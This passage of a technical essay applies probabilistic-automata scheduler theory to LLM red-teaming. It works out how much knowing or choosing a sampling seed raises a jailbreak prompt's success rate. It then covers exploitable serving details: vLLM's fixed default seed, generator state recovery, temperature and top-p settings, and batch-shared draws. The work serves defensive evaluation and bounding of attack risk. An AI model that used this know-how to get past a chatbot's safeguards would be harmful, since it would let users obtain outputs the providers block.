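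However, the rule constrains the scheduler only when the final states are bisimilar, which makes it too weak for a secret that affects later events. In the early-coin process, the two histories after the toss have the same trace. But if the delivery of each number is a visible action, delivering a 0 leads to success from one of the two final states and to failure from the other, so the states are not bisimilar. The rule therefore doesn't apply, the scheduler can use the result of the toss, and the maximum is still 1. The definition was designed for anonymity, where the secret should make no difference to anything that happens later.

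*Safe Equivalences for Security Properties*, by Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, has no such condition. It divides the scheduler into a global part, which decides which component moves next (or which two exchange a message), and a local part for each component, which settles the choices inside it. For each step of a history, the global scheduler sees which components could move, which one did, and what action it took, with secret actions blanked out. It must make the same choice after any two histories that give it the same view. A local scheduler may use only its own component's history.

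If two separate components offer the 0 and the 1, the global scheduler can't tell the two results of the coin toss apart, and the maximum falls to 1/2. The scheduler can still exploit a secret that affects who is ready to move. For instance, it can detect a payer who is slow to get ready.

### Each component decides for itself

A distributed system may have no central scheduler that could misuse what it sees. Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, study schedulers made up of one local scheduler per component. Each local scheduler chooses using only the past values of the variables its component can read. In their example, one man tosses a coin and keeps it covered, and another guesses the result. The probability of a correct guess can reach 1 under the standard scheduler, but only 1/2 if the guesser's choices depend only on what he can read.

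The bound still covers a good deal of cooperation between attackers. It takes the worst combination of local schedulers, so components can in effect agree on a plan beforehand, and they can pass information through shared variables. In this model all the components move in step, so there is no choice of which moves next. Where components take turns, that choice has to be made, and it could reveal a secret, as the speaking order does at the cryptographers' table. *Switched Probabilistic I/O Automata* (Cheung, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) avoids the problem by making components hand over control explicitly, so that at most one is active at any time.

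Luca de Alfaro had earlier kept a single scheduler but limited what it could see. The modeller sorts the states into groups, and the scheduler sees only which group the system is in. Canetti and colleagues observe that this is essentially a "partially observable Markov decision process", a model that reinforcement learning researchers use for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. An output-only attacker on a chatbot likewise sees only part of the system.

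### The worst case becomes impossible to compute

For standard schedulers, a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the maximum probability of reaching a bad state. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can calculate or even approximate this maximum for distributed schedulers.

Their proof needs only two components, and only one of them makes choices. The first is a finite-state machine that moves at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the latest letter it has received. The second chooses the letters one at a time, without seeing the machine's state. The problem is to find the highest probability of ever reaching a given target state, over all ways of supplying letters. No algorithm can approximate this probability to within a given tolerance *δ* for every such system. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether the probability is above or below a given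 threshold, such as 0.01.

The proof relies on an earlier result about machines of this kind. Suppose a machine is known to be one of two types: either some sequence of letters leads it to the target with probability above 1 − *ε*, or no sequence does so with probability above *ε*. However small *ε* is, no algorithm can always tell which type the machine is. Setting *ε* = 0.005 shows that no algorithm can achieve even a tolerance of 0.49. An estimate that close would be above 0.5 for every machine of the first type and below 0.5 for every machine of the second, so it would tell them apart.

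The difficulty arises because the scheduler can't see the current state. If it could, its best choice would depend on that state alone, and there would be only finitely many strategies to compare. Instead, it must rely on the probability of being in each state. These probabilities depend on all the letters so far and can take infinitely many values. Giro and D'Argenio show that the result also holds for switched automata and for de Alfaro's partial-information schedulers.

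The theorem concerns a method that would work for every system, and it leaves several weaker options open:

- With a limit on the number of steps, there are only finitely many plans to compare, and the maximum is computable in principle. In practice there may be far too many plans. A prompt of just 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10<sup>50</sup> forms.
- A search through particular plans gives lower bounds that improve over time, but in general nobody can tell how far they still are from the maximum. A red-teamer who keeps looking for better attacks is in the same situation.
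- The maximum over all standard schedulers is still a valid upper bound. It may be a poor one, as it is for the guessed coin, where it gives 1 instead of 1/2. Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti (2014), in *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, describe such values as over-estimations when the components share little information.

Giro and D'Argenio (2009) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems* that distributed schedulers gain nothing in the worst case by choosing at random, so a search can leave out randomised strategies.

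A bound that fits the real attacker is harder to compute than the standard maximum. If the standard maximum is already low enough, the analyst doesn't need to restrict the scheduler. If it is too high, the restrictions are worth the extra work, but a general-purpose algorithm is no longer available, so the analyst needs a proof for the particular system, like the exchange of Ana and Ben.

### From the part to the whole

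Engineers usually verify a system in pieces, and a restriction that works for a piece may not work for the system that contains it. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi give an example with labels. Two processes, *P* and *Q*, both perform action *a* and then action *b*. The actions are labeled *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub> in *P*, and *l*<sub>3</sub> and *l*<sub>4</sub> in *Q*. No test can distinguish *P* from *Q*.

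We can now place each process in a larger system that tosses a fair coin. After heads, the system performs *a* and then *c*, with the labels *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub>. After tails, it runs the process we placed in it. A test offers two tracks, "*a* then *b*" and "*a* then *c*", and signals success when either track is complete. If the process is *Q*, the scheduler can tell heads from tails by the labels, so it picks the right track and succeeds with probability 1. If the process is *P*, the labels are the same after heads and tails, so the scheduler has to pick a track blindly and succeeds with probability 1/2.

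The cause is an accidental overlap of labels, which hid a toss. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prove that equivalent processes remain equivalent inside a larger system if the rest of the system uses fresh labels and does not use the operator for an open choice between alternatives. If two teams had labelled their parts separately, they could easily miss the overlap, and it would make the combined system look safer than it is.

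With distributed schedulers, the bound depends heavily on how the modeller divides the system into components. Suppose the coin-tosser and the guesser are two programs on one computer. The guess is right with probability at most 1/2 if the modeller treats them as separate components, but the maximum is 1 if the modeller treats the computer as one component, because its scheduler can then read the coin before guessing. The correct division depends on whether one program can read the other's memory, which is a fact about the computer that can't be derived from the mathematics.

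Canetti and colleagues avoid this kind of trouble by including the environment in their definition. One system "implements" another if, in every possible environment, each task schedule of the first system can be matched by a task schedule of the second that produces the same distribution of visible behaviour. If the first system implements the second, it still does after the same third component is added to both, because that component and its environment together form another environment. This makes the theorem easy to prove. The harder part is showing that one system implements another, since the argument has to cover every environment.

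### A scheduler that helps the defender

So far the scheduler has been treated as an opponent. This is the "demonic" reading of open choices, in which a system is safe only if it is safe however those choices turn out. Under the "angelic" reading, the choices turn out in the system's favour whenever they can. Few people would deliberately assume this about an attacker, but some standard definitions of security include the assumption implicitly.

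*Epistemic Strategies and Games on Concurrent Processes* (Chatzikokolakis, Knight and Panangaden, 2009) describes a voting system that publishes the names of everyone who has voted, in arbitrary order. Under one common definition, the system is anonymous because the same lists are possible however people voted. But a demonic scheduler could always list one candidate's supporters first, and anyone who knew this would learn a great deal about the votes. The definition requires only that each list be possible under other votes, not that the scheduler would ever produce it in those cases.

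Alvim and colleagues give a clearer example of the mistake. A process sends a secret letter, either *a* or *b*, to one of three receivers, and the model doesn't specify which one. The first receiver always prints *a*, the second always prints *b*, and the third prints the secret. The system is clearly unsafe because the third receiver reveals the secret, but it passes the test of possible outputs because both letters can appear whatever the secret is. It also passes a stricter test based on bisimilarity, which requires every step under one secret to have a matching step under the other.

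The scheduler helps the system in the matching step. If the secret is *a* and the third receiver prints *a*, the system with secret *b* must also produce an *a*, which it can do only by sending its letter to the first receiver. If the secret is *b* and the third receiver prints *b*, the system with secret *a* must send its letter to the second. The scheduler that makes the match must therefore know the secret and use it to protect the system. Alvim and colleagues point out that this involves two separate assumptions, that the scheduler is fully informed and that it acts in the defender's favor. A restricted scheduler that can't see the secret could not give this help.

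Alvim and colleagues address both assumptions by admitting only schedulers whose global part can't see the secret, and by comparing what each component does instead of the output alone. The third receiver prints *a* under one secret, so it would have to print *a* under the other too. It prints *b*, so the system fails, as it should. They prove that systems that pass the repaired tests hide their secrets from an attacker who cooperates with the global scheduler, and that their repaired version of bisimilarity carries over from parts to larger systems. The repair still allows some helpful choices inside a component, because an attacker can't control them.

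Leaving a choice open is therefore no substitute for making it at random. In the example, the first two receivers work as decoys only if something ensures that they sometimes get the letter. If the choice of receiver is left open, the scheduler can always pick the third, and then an observer who assumes the printed letter is the secret is always right. If the designers instead have the receiver picked at random, with probability 1/3 each, that observer is right 2/3 of the time.

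## How much does knowing future draws add?

The restrictions described so far hide random choices that the system has already made. They did not need to hide future ones, because the standard scheduler has no information about the next coin toss. In models of timed systems, however, a scheduler can sometimes determine what will happen. These models give a first indication of what an attacker gains from knowing a seed.

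### Schedulers that see the future

A stochastic automaton is a model of a system with random delays, such as a machine that breaks down and waits for repair. It keeps time with clocks. Whenever a clock starts, the model draws a random running time for it, and some steps become possible only when the clock stops. D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues (2017), in *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata*, give an example that amounts to a bet:

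1. Two clocks start together. Each runs for a random time between 0 and 1, with all times equally likely.
2. While both clocks are still running, the scheduler bets on which will stop first.
3. The scheduler wins if it picked the right clock.

The clocks are identical, so a scheduler that can't see the running times wins with probability 1/2 whatever it does. But the model draws both times at the start and stores them in the state. The standard scheduler sees the whole state, so it can bet on the clock with the shorter time and win with probability 1.

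Researchers call a scheduler *prophetic* if it can use the timing of future random events, and *non-prophetic* if it can't. A prophetic scheduler is much like an attacker who knows the seed, because both can use random draws that are already fixed but haven't yet taken effect. A clock's running time is drawn before the clock stops, and a chatbot's seed fixes the draws for tokens that the software has not yet picked.

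An early attempt to prevent prophecy redrew the remaining times of all running clocks at every step, so that anything the scheduler had seen would soon be out of date. As D'Argenio and colleagues recount, later work showed that this still allowed prophecy and, worse, let the scheduler control the future. It could look at the current times and take harmless steps to redraw them until they were favorable, which researchers call "divine" scheduling. Fresh draws therefore protect a system only if the adversary has to commit to an action before the draw. If a prompt succeeds on 1 in 1,000 draws, an attacker who could inspect each draw and ask for another would need about 1,000 redraws on average to find one that works.

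For the systems they study, D'Argenio and colleagues choose the simpler remedy of leaving the running times in the state and hiding them from the scheduler.

### What partial knowledge is worth

D'Argenio and colleagues then compare schedulers that see different parts of the state and the history. They call one class of schedulers stronger than another if it does at least as well on every automaton and better on at least one. Every non-prophetic class turns out to be strictly weaker than the class that sees the running times as well. This gives an order but not a size, and the size varies a good deal even between simple bets:

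| Clocks running when the scheduler bets | What the scheduler sees | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both running times | 1 |
| Both | Only which clock will stop first | 1 |
| Both | Neither running time | 1/2 |
| One (the other starts after the bet) | The first clock's running time | 3/4 |
| One (the other starts after the bet) | Nothing about the running time | 1/2 |

The 3/4 comes from betting on the first clock if its time is at most 1/2, and on the second clock otherwise. If the first clock's time is *t*, the second runs longer with probability 1 − *t*, which averages 3/4 for *t* between 0 and 1/2. The case where *t* is above 1/2 is symmetrical.

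Real decisions are often made when some random outcomes are known and others are not. *Classic and Non-Prophetic Model Checking for Hybrid Petri Nets with Stochastic Firings* (Pilch, Hartmanns and Remke, 2020) gives the example of an electric car that charges overnight for a random time. In the morning, its owner chooses between it and a petrol car, then drives a random distance. The owner knows the charge but not the distance. A prophetic owner would know both, and one who had to choose the evening before would know neither. Pilch and colleagues do not count using the charge level as prophecy, because the modeller deliberately made it visible. They consider true prophecy impossible in most real applications.

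Memory is also more useful to a scheduler that can't see the future. D'Argenio and colleagues prove that a scheduler that sees the whole current state, including the running times, gains nothing from remembering how it got there. A non-prophetic scheduler can gain a lot. In one of their automata, it wins with probability 1 if it remembers which of two clocks has already stopped, and with probability 1/2 if it doesn't.

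A good scheduler may be hard to find even when it has all the information it needs. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* also reports a random search for good schedulers. One test case was a bet in which the first clock had a head start. A scheduler that saw the running times and the elapsed time could always win, but the search tried 10,000 schedulers at each of three levels of rounding, and the best one won only about 79% of the time. Similarly, if a red team is given the seed and makes little use of it, that does not show that the seed is useless.

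Prophetic schedulers remain common in verification despite being unrealistic. In *Maximizing Reachability Probabilities in Rectangular Automata with Random Clocks*, Delicaris, Schupp and colleagues (2023) defend them as well suited to worst-case analysis. The model checker in D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri's *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) also computes bounds that cover prophetic schedulers.

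The method also lets the scheduler choose part of each draw. For a running time between 0 and 5, the software might first pick one half of the range at random, either 0 to 2.5 or 2.5 to 5. The scheduler then chooses the exact time within that half. This extra freedom can only raise the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and the user can tighten it with narrower intervals.

### A theorem that seems to make randomness useless

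A well-known theorem about online algorithms might suggest that a strong enough adversary defeats randomness without knowing the seed at all. Ben-David and colleagues first presented it in 1990. It concerns costs rather than success rates. An online algorithm has ratio *c* if its expected cost is at most *c* times what the adversary pays to answer the same requests, plus a constant. The adversary therefore has to answer its own requests too, and the three standard adversaries differ partly in when they do so:

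- The *oblivious* adversary writes all its requests in advance and answers them in the cheapest way.
- The *adaptive online* adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers, but must give its own answer immediately, before the algorithm does.
- The *adaptive offline* adversary also chooses its requests one by one, but answers them all at the end, when it knows the whole sequence.

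A game adapted from Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers added, shows the value of waiting. The game has 1,000 cards in 500 pairs. The algorithm takes a card at random, and the adversary takes one too, possibly the same one. The adversary then calls out a card. A player's penalty is 1 for holding the called card, 100 for its partner and 10 for any other card.

An oblivious adversary chooses which card to call in advance and takes that card, so it pays 1. The algorithm pays (1 + 100 + 998 × 10)/1,000 on average, or about 10. An adaptive online adversary must take its card before it sees the algorithm's. It can then call the partner of the algorithm's card, making the algorithm pay 100, but the adversary will usually pay 10, so the ratio is still about 10. An adaptive offline adversary calls the partner of the algorithm's card and then takes the called card, so the algorithm pays 100 and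 the adversary pays 1.

The theorem is that if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against every adaptive offline adversary, then a deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. In *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) write that researchers therefore do not consider randomisation against this adversary.

The proof treats the problem as a game that the adversary wins if it pushes the algorithm's cost above the promised ratio:

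1. Suppose the adversary has a strategy that beats every deterministic algorithm. A randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so the same strategy also beats it on average. This contradicts the assumption that some randomised algorithm keeps to the ratio.
2. The adversary therefore has no winning strategy at the start. Whatever it requests, the algorithm must have an answer that leaves the adversary without a winning strategy, since otherwise that request would have been the first move of one.
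3. An algorithm that always gives such an answer never loses, and it needs no randomness.

Randomness even makes some algorithms perform worse. The computer from the first section, for example, must choose which of *K* pages to drop from its fast memory. With *K* = 100, dropping a random page achieves a ratio of 100 against adaptive online adversaries. An adaptive offline adversary can raise this ratio to *K*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*), or about 519, while good deterministic rules still guarantee 100.

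However, the theorem proves only that a suitable deterministic algorithm exists. Ben-David and colleagues cite a result by Deng and Mahajan about a game in which a program with access to random numbers can match the adversary's cost, but no deterministic program can keep its cost within any fixed multiple of the adversary's.

The theorem also gives no reason to assume that an attacker knows the seed. Despite its name, the adaptive offline adversary sees only past answers, like an output-only adversary, and cannot foresee draws. Its extra power comes from answering its own requests with hindsight. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't answer their own requests, so this hindsight wouldn't help them.

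### Hidden, known and chosen seeds

One step of the proof does carry over to chatbots: a randomised program is a random choice among deterministic ones. For a chatbot, the seed makes that choice. Let *x* be an attack, such as a prompt, and let *r* be the seed. Once both are fixed, the answer is fixed too, apart from the numerical noise mentioned earlier. Write bad(*x*, *r*) if the answer is harmful. Then

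max<sub>*x*</sub> Pr<sub>*r*</sub>[bad(*x*, *r*)] ≤ Pr<sub>*r*</sub>[some *x* has bad(*x*, *r*)] ≤ *B*,

where *B* is 1 if any pair (*x*, *r*) is bad and 0 if none is.

The first inequality holds because whenever the attack with the highest success rate works on a seed, at least one attack works on that seed. The second holds because a probability is never more than 1, and the middle probability is 0 if there are no bad pairs.

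Each of the three quantities is the highest success rate that a particular adversary can reach:

- **Hidden seed:** the left-hand quantity belongs to an attacker with one attempt who doesn't know the seed. The best this attacker can do is send the prompt that works on the most seeds.
- **Known seed:** the middle quantity belongs to a seed-aware attacker, who learns the seed and then picks the prompt. This attacker succeeds whenever at least one prompt works on that seed.
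- **Chosen seed:** the right-hand quantity belongs to a seed-choosing attacker, who picks both and needs only one bad pair.

A small example has three prompts and four equally likely seeds:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| Prompt B | harmful | safe | safe | safe |
| Prompt C | safe | safe | harmful | safe |

If the seed is hidden from the attacker, every prompt succeeds with probability 1/4. If the attacker knows the seed, they can send prompt A or B when it is 1 and prompt C when it is 3, which raises the probability of success to 1/2. If the attacker can choose the seed, they can set it to 1, send prompt A and always succeed.

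Delicaris and colleagues define the prophetic maximum as the middle quantity. For each scheduler, they find the set of random values on which it reaches the goal, then calculate the probability of the union of these sets. In the two-clock bet, each pair of running times is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Betting on the first clock wins in the half of the square where its time is shorter, and betting on the second wins in the other half. Each bet wins with probability 1/2, but the two halves cover the whole square, so the prophetic scheduler wins with probability 1.

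An attacker may also know something about the seed without knowing all of it. Suppose the attacker observes a clue *s* before choosing a prompt. The best success rate is then

Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> Pr<sub>*r*</sub>[bad(*x*, *r*) and clue *s*].

No term in this sum can exceed the hidden-seed rate, so a clue with *k* possible values multiplies that rate by at most *k*. One bit of information about the seed can therefore at most double the success rate. To raise a 0.1% success rate to certainty, an attacker needs a clue with at least 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits. This limit helps a defender who can show that very little about the seed leaks, but it gives no protection against an attacker who recovers a whole 32-bit seed, as Mächtle and colleagues did.

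### A thousand prompts

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts, and each works on 0.1% of seeds. If the seed is hidden, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, whichever prompt the attacker sends. If the attacker knows the seed, the success rate depends on whether the prompts work on the same seeds or on different ones.

If all the prompts work on the same seeds, no prompt works on the other 99.9% of seeds. An attacker who knows the seed can then predict whether the attempt will succeed but is no more likely to succeed. If the prompts work independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63.2%. If no two prompts work on the same seed, together they cover every seed, and the attacker always succeeds.

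There are also cases in between. Suppose the prompts fall into groups, where the prompts in a group all work on the same seeds and the groups are independent of one another. The known-seed rate then depends on the number of groups:

| How the prompts overlap | Hidden seed | Known seed | Chosen seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on the same seeds | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 independent groups of 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 100% |
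| 100 independent groups of 10 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100% |
| All independent | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| No two work on the same seed | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who knows the seed may gain little more from a thousand rewordings of one trick than from a single prompt, but could gain a great deal from a few hundred unrelated tricks.

The hidden-seed rate stays at 0.1% however many such prompts the attacker collects, because they can send only one. The known-seed rate can keep rising as the collection grows. It cannot exceed the sum of the individual success rates, but that limit soon stops being useful, because two thousand prompts at 0.1% each add up to 200%.

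All these figures are for one attempt, and repeated attempts can raise the success rate even when the seed stays secret. The known-seed figures also assume that the attacker can work out which prompt suits the seed. With an open model, the attacker could run a private copy on all 1,000 prompts and then send the one that worked. The target system would receive only one request, so limiting the number of attempts wouldn't help.

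If the attacker can choose the seed, the success rate of individual prompts is almost irrelevant. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, so a prompt that works once in a billion runs should work on about four of them. The attacker still has to find one, which could take about a billion trial runs. But a bound below 100% against this attacker requires that no combination of prompt and seed produces a bad output.

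### Why the overlap is hard to guess

The overlap depends on the sampling software as well as the prompts. Suppose the seed fixes the draws for the first token, and an attack works only if that token is "Sure", which has probability 0.001 for every prompt.

The segment method lays out the tokens in a fixed order, such as their order in the vocabulary. If "Sure" comes last, its segment always runs from 0.999 to 1, and all the prompts work on the same seeds. If it comes in the middle, the start of its segment depends on the total probability of the tokens before it, which varies from prompt to prompt. In an extreme case, 1,000 prompts could place the segment in 1,000 positions that together cover the interval from 0 to 1. An attacker who knew that the draw was 0.4217 would then send the prompt whose "Sure" segment runs from 0.421 to 0.422, and would be certain to succeed.

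Under the ratio method, each token has its own random number. Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts leaves only two candidates: "Sure", with probability 0.001, and a refusal word, different for each prompt, with probability 0.999. A very small random number for "Sure" helps all the prompts, so the prompts tend to work on the same seeds. A seed-aware attacker does best by picking the prompt whose refusal word has the largest random number, which succeeds about 0.75% of the time.

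With the segment method, the same prompts would put "Sure" at one end of the interval or the other, depending on whether it comes before or after the refusal word. The known-seed rate would be 0.1% if "Sure" always fell at the same end, and 0.2% if both ends occurred. The model, the prompts and each prompt's 0.1% success rate are the same under both methods, but knowing the seed helps the attacker several times more under the ratio method.

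A tester can measure the overlap by running every prompt on the same set of seeds and counting the seeds on which at least one prompt works. If each prompt runs on its own unrecorded seeds, the individual success rates are the same on average, but the tester can't measure the overlap. Even the shared-seed test gives only a lower bound on the known-seed rate, apart from sampling error, because an attacker may have prompts that the tester never tried. Without a shared-seed test, if each of 1,000 prompts succeeds 0.1% of the time, the known-seed rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

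## Which draws in an AI system can an attacker see or set?

In the example of a thousand prompts, an attacker who succeeded 0.1% of the time without knowing the seed could succeed anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of the time by knowing it. Whether an attacker can find out or control a random draw depends on which draw it is and how the attacker accesses the system.

### An inventory of draws

Reading a token doesn't reveal the exact draw behind it, so the table covers only the results of random choices, as an ordinary user sees them.

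| Random choice | Does the user see the result? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the answer | Yes | New draw for each token |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | No, or only in summary | New draw for each token |
| Which model handles the request | Sometimes | One request, one conversation or longer |
| Randomised defence | Rarely | One request, or as long as the system runs |
| An agent's action | Yes, if the user can read the transcript | New draw for each action, but the result stays in the transcript |

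Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide that text. The software samples the reasoning token by token, just like the answer. If hidden reasoning determines whether the model helps, the user can't see the decisive draw. The user also can't tell how many draws came before the answer. An attacker who knows the seed and has a copy of the model can still generate the reasoning.

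Routing means choosing which of several models answers a request. It can follow fixed rules or be random, for example when a provider tries out a new model on some of its users. Suppose 5% of accounts get the new model, and a certain prompt works 10% of the time on the new model and 0.1% of the time on the old one. The average success rate over all accounts is about 0.6%. If the service draws a model again for each request, each attempt has that 0.6% chance of success. If each account keeps its model, an attacker who notices which accounts have the new one can use only those and succeed 10% of the time.

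Some defences randomly alter each prompt before the model reads it. Others make a random choice once and keep it, such as a secret phrase in the system prompt. The user normally sees only whether the request went through. Each reply therefore gives an attacker a little information about a secret that stays the same, but doesn't help them predict a choice that is made anew for each request.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer. Its actions and their results go into a transcript, which it reads before each new action. Several agents may share one transcript. An attacker who can read the transcript learns the result of every past action before making a move.

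Such an attacker doesn't see the random numbers that selected the actions, whereas a full-history adversary does. With fresh draws this makes no difference, because what happens next depends on the action, not on the number that selected it. The two adversaries differ only if the system keeps something the transcript doesn't show, such as hidden reasoning, a persistent defence or the state of a random number generator.

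### What users can set

People who download a model's weights and run it on their own computer control all its draws. PyTorch's *Generator*, a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, lists commands for setting the random number generator's seed and for saving and restoring its complete state. But these users hardly need a seed, because they could make the software pick "Sure" whatever the draw. A bound on randomly sampled outputs therefore does little to protect against them. A private copy is more useful for rehearsing an attack on somebody else's server that runs the same model.

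On a hosted service, the provider decides what users may set. This varies between services and versions, so a tester needs to check the interface under test.

Some interfaces accept a seed with each request. In an example in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the client sends the seed 42 with its prompt. The server then gives that request its own random number generator, so other users' requests don't draw from it.

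A client who can set the seed is a seed-choosing adversary, although the advantage may be smaller than it sounds. If an attacker can search for a good seed only by sending the prompt with different seeds, they are just making repeated attempts, and the first success already delivers the harmful answer. Setting the seed helps much more if the attacker can search on a private copy of the system and then send a single request with the seed that worked.

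Knowing a draw is little use without the token probabilities. A draw of 0.9993 helps only an attacker who knows that it falls in the range assigned to "Sure". Mächtle and colleagues write that many providers offer interfaces that return these probabilities. The probabilities also help an attacker who knows nothing about the seed, because one request can show that "Sure" has a probability of 0.001, which would otherwise take thousands of attempts to estimate.

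Users can often change the probabilities themselves through a setting called temperature. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard definition, in which the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i* at temperature 1, this amounts to

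*p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*T*)</sup> = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

At temperature 2, the probability of "Sure" in the running example rises from 0.1% to 2.2%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them one by one until their total probability passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 keeps only "Sorry" and "I", so the software can never pick "Sure". Mächtle and colleagues report that OpenAI, Grok and Mixtral use a default threshold of 1, which removes nothing. A success rate measured at one setting therefore doesn't bound the success rate of a user who can choose another.

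### Default seeds and generators

If nobody sets a seed, the serving software has to get one from somewhere.

| Software | Generator | Seed if nobody sets one |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM on NVIDIA graphics processors | Philox | 0 |
| llama.cpp | Mersenne Twister | 32-bit number from the computer's random device or clock |
| Hugging Face Transformers | PyTorch's (Philox on NVIDIA graphics processors) | Left to PyTorch, which can take one from the random device or clock |

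The llama.cpp entry comes from a change to the program's source code, *llama : move random seed generation to the samplers*.

vLLM's default matters most here, because anyone can look it up. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current version always has a seed, and users cannot switch it off. The reason is technical. vLLM can spread its work over several processes, and for some features these must all sample the same tokens, so they need the same random numbers.

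A public seed doesn't immediately reveal the next draw. Requests without their own seeds share a generator, so the numbers a request receives depend on its place among the other requests and on how many draws the server has already made. On a busy server, an outsider doesn't know either, but an attacker can partly observe and partly create the traffic that determines them. If the server has just restarted and has no other users, the attacker has little left to guess.

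Two papers from 2026 disagree about which random number generator vLLM uses. Mächtle and colleagues name Philox, while You and colleagues write that the default is the Mersenne Twister. The documentation supports Philox for NVIDIA GPUs. On these GPUs, vLLM's sampling code gets its random numbers from either PyTorch or the FlashInfer library. PyTorch uses Philox there, and FlashInfer's documentation also describes Philox. Both groups also write that the Transformers library uses the Mersenne Twister, but PyTorch's documentation contradicts this for NVIDIA GPUs.

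The answer is different on other hardware. On most ordinary processors, vLLM draws a 31-bit number for each token and expands it with a third generator, SplitMix64. The answer may also change with the software. vLLM's developers have rewritten the part that runs the model, and the *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes a sampler that computes random numbers directly from a seed, but does not name the algorithm.

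How much an attacker learns from a leak depends on the generator. You et al. note that an attacker can reconstruct the Mersenne Twister's whole state from 624 consecutive outputs. Philox computes each number from the seed and a position in the stream, so anyone who has both can compute any draw directly, past or future. Philox therefore lacks the backtracking resistance that NIST requires of generators meant for security.

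vLLM's code also contains a case where requests are not independent of one another. On one type of AMD graphics processor, if no request has its own seed and no filter such as top-p is active, the sampler can draw one set of random numbers and use it for every request in the batch. Suppose an attacker sends the 1-in-1,000 prompt 100 times at once and all the copies land in the same batch. They all get the same first token, numerical noise aside, so the chance of at least one "Sure" is 0.1% instead of 9.5%. That is good for the defender, but a tester who counted the 100 answers as independent would be wrong. Sharing also means that an attacker's own answer contains clues about the draws behind other users' answers.

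### Why a seed may not reproduce an answer

Even with the right seed, a server may give a different answer the second time. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

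A server processes several users' requests together, and it divides up its sums differently depending on how many there are. Each user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. A popular explanation for such differences is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

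The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, where chance should play no part, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with "batch-invariant" versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

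Other developers have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, another serving program. vLLM offers a beta version that the operator has to switch on, and it guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software version. Dividing a model among a different number of graphics processors also changes the order of the sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) addresses this problem with calculations that give identical results for any number of processors.

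Besides numerical noise, a change of sampler can be an obstacle. If a request has its own seed, vLLM can't use FlashInfer and falls back on the ratio method. The two samplers pick tokens with the same probabilities but may pick different tokens in a particular run.

### Why numerical noise is not a defence

A leaked seed can help an attacker even if nobody can reproduce the answer reliably, because noise changes a token only when the draw falls close to a boundary. A seed-aware attacker can wait for a draw of 0.9995, in the middle of the "Sure" segment. To spoil the attack, the noise would have to cut the probability of "Sure" by half. If noise spoils an attack with probability *δ*, it lowers the attacker's success rate by at most *δ*. An attacker whose predictions fail one time in ten still succeeds 90% of the time with a prompt that would work 0.1% of the time on random draws.

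Noise also tends to change the output only after many tokens. In the Feynman test, the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, and a chatbot has often begun to refuse or comply long before that. Long reasoning gives noise more opportunity to affect the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into entirely different chains of thought. This makes such a model's answer harder to predict from its seed, but how much harder depends on the model, the prompt and the server.

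More fundamentally, this noise does not come from a known distribution. The server does the same calculations whenever it receives exactly the same requests, but the batch size depends on who else is using the server. In the theory of probabilistic automata, this makes batch size a nondeterministic choice, meaning one with no assigned probabilities, so a bound has to hold for every possible batch size. An attacker can influence the batch size by sending extra requests or waiting for a quiet hour. An operator might also remove the noise entirely by turning on batch invariance to track down a bug.

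### Replaying answers to catch a dishonest server

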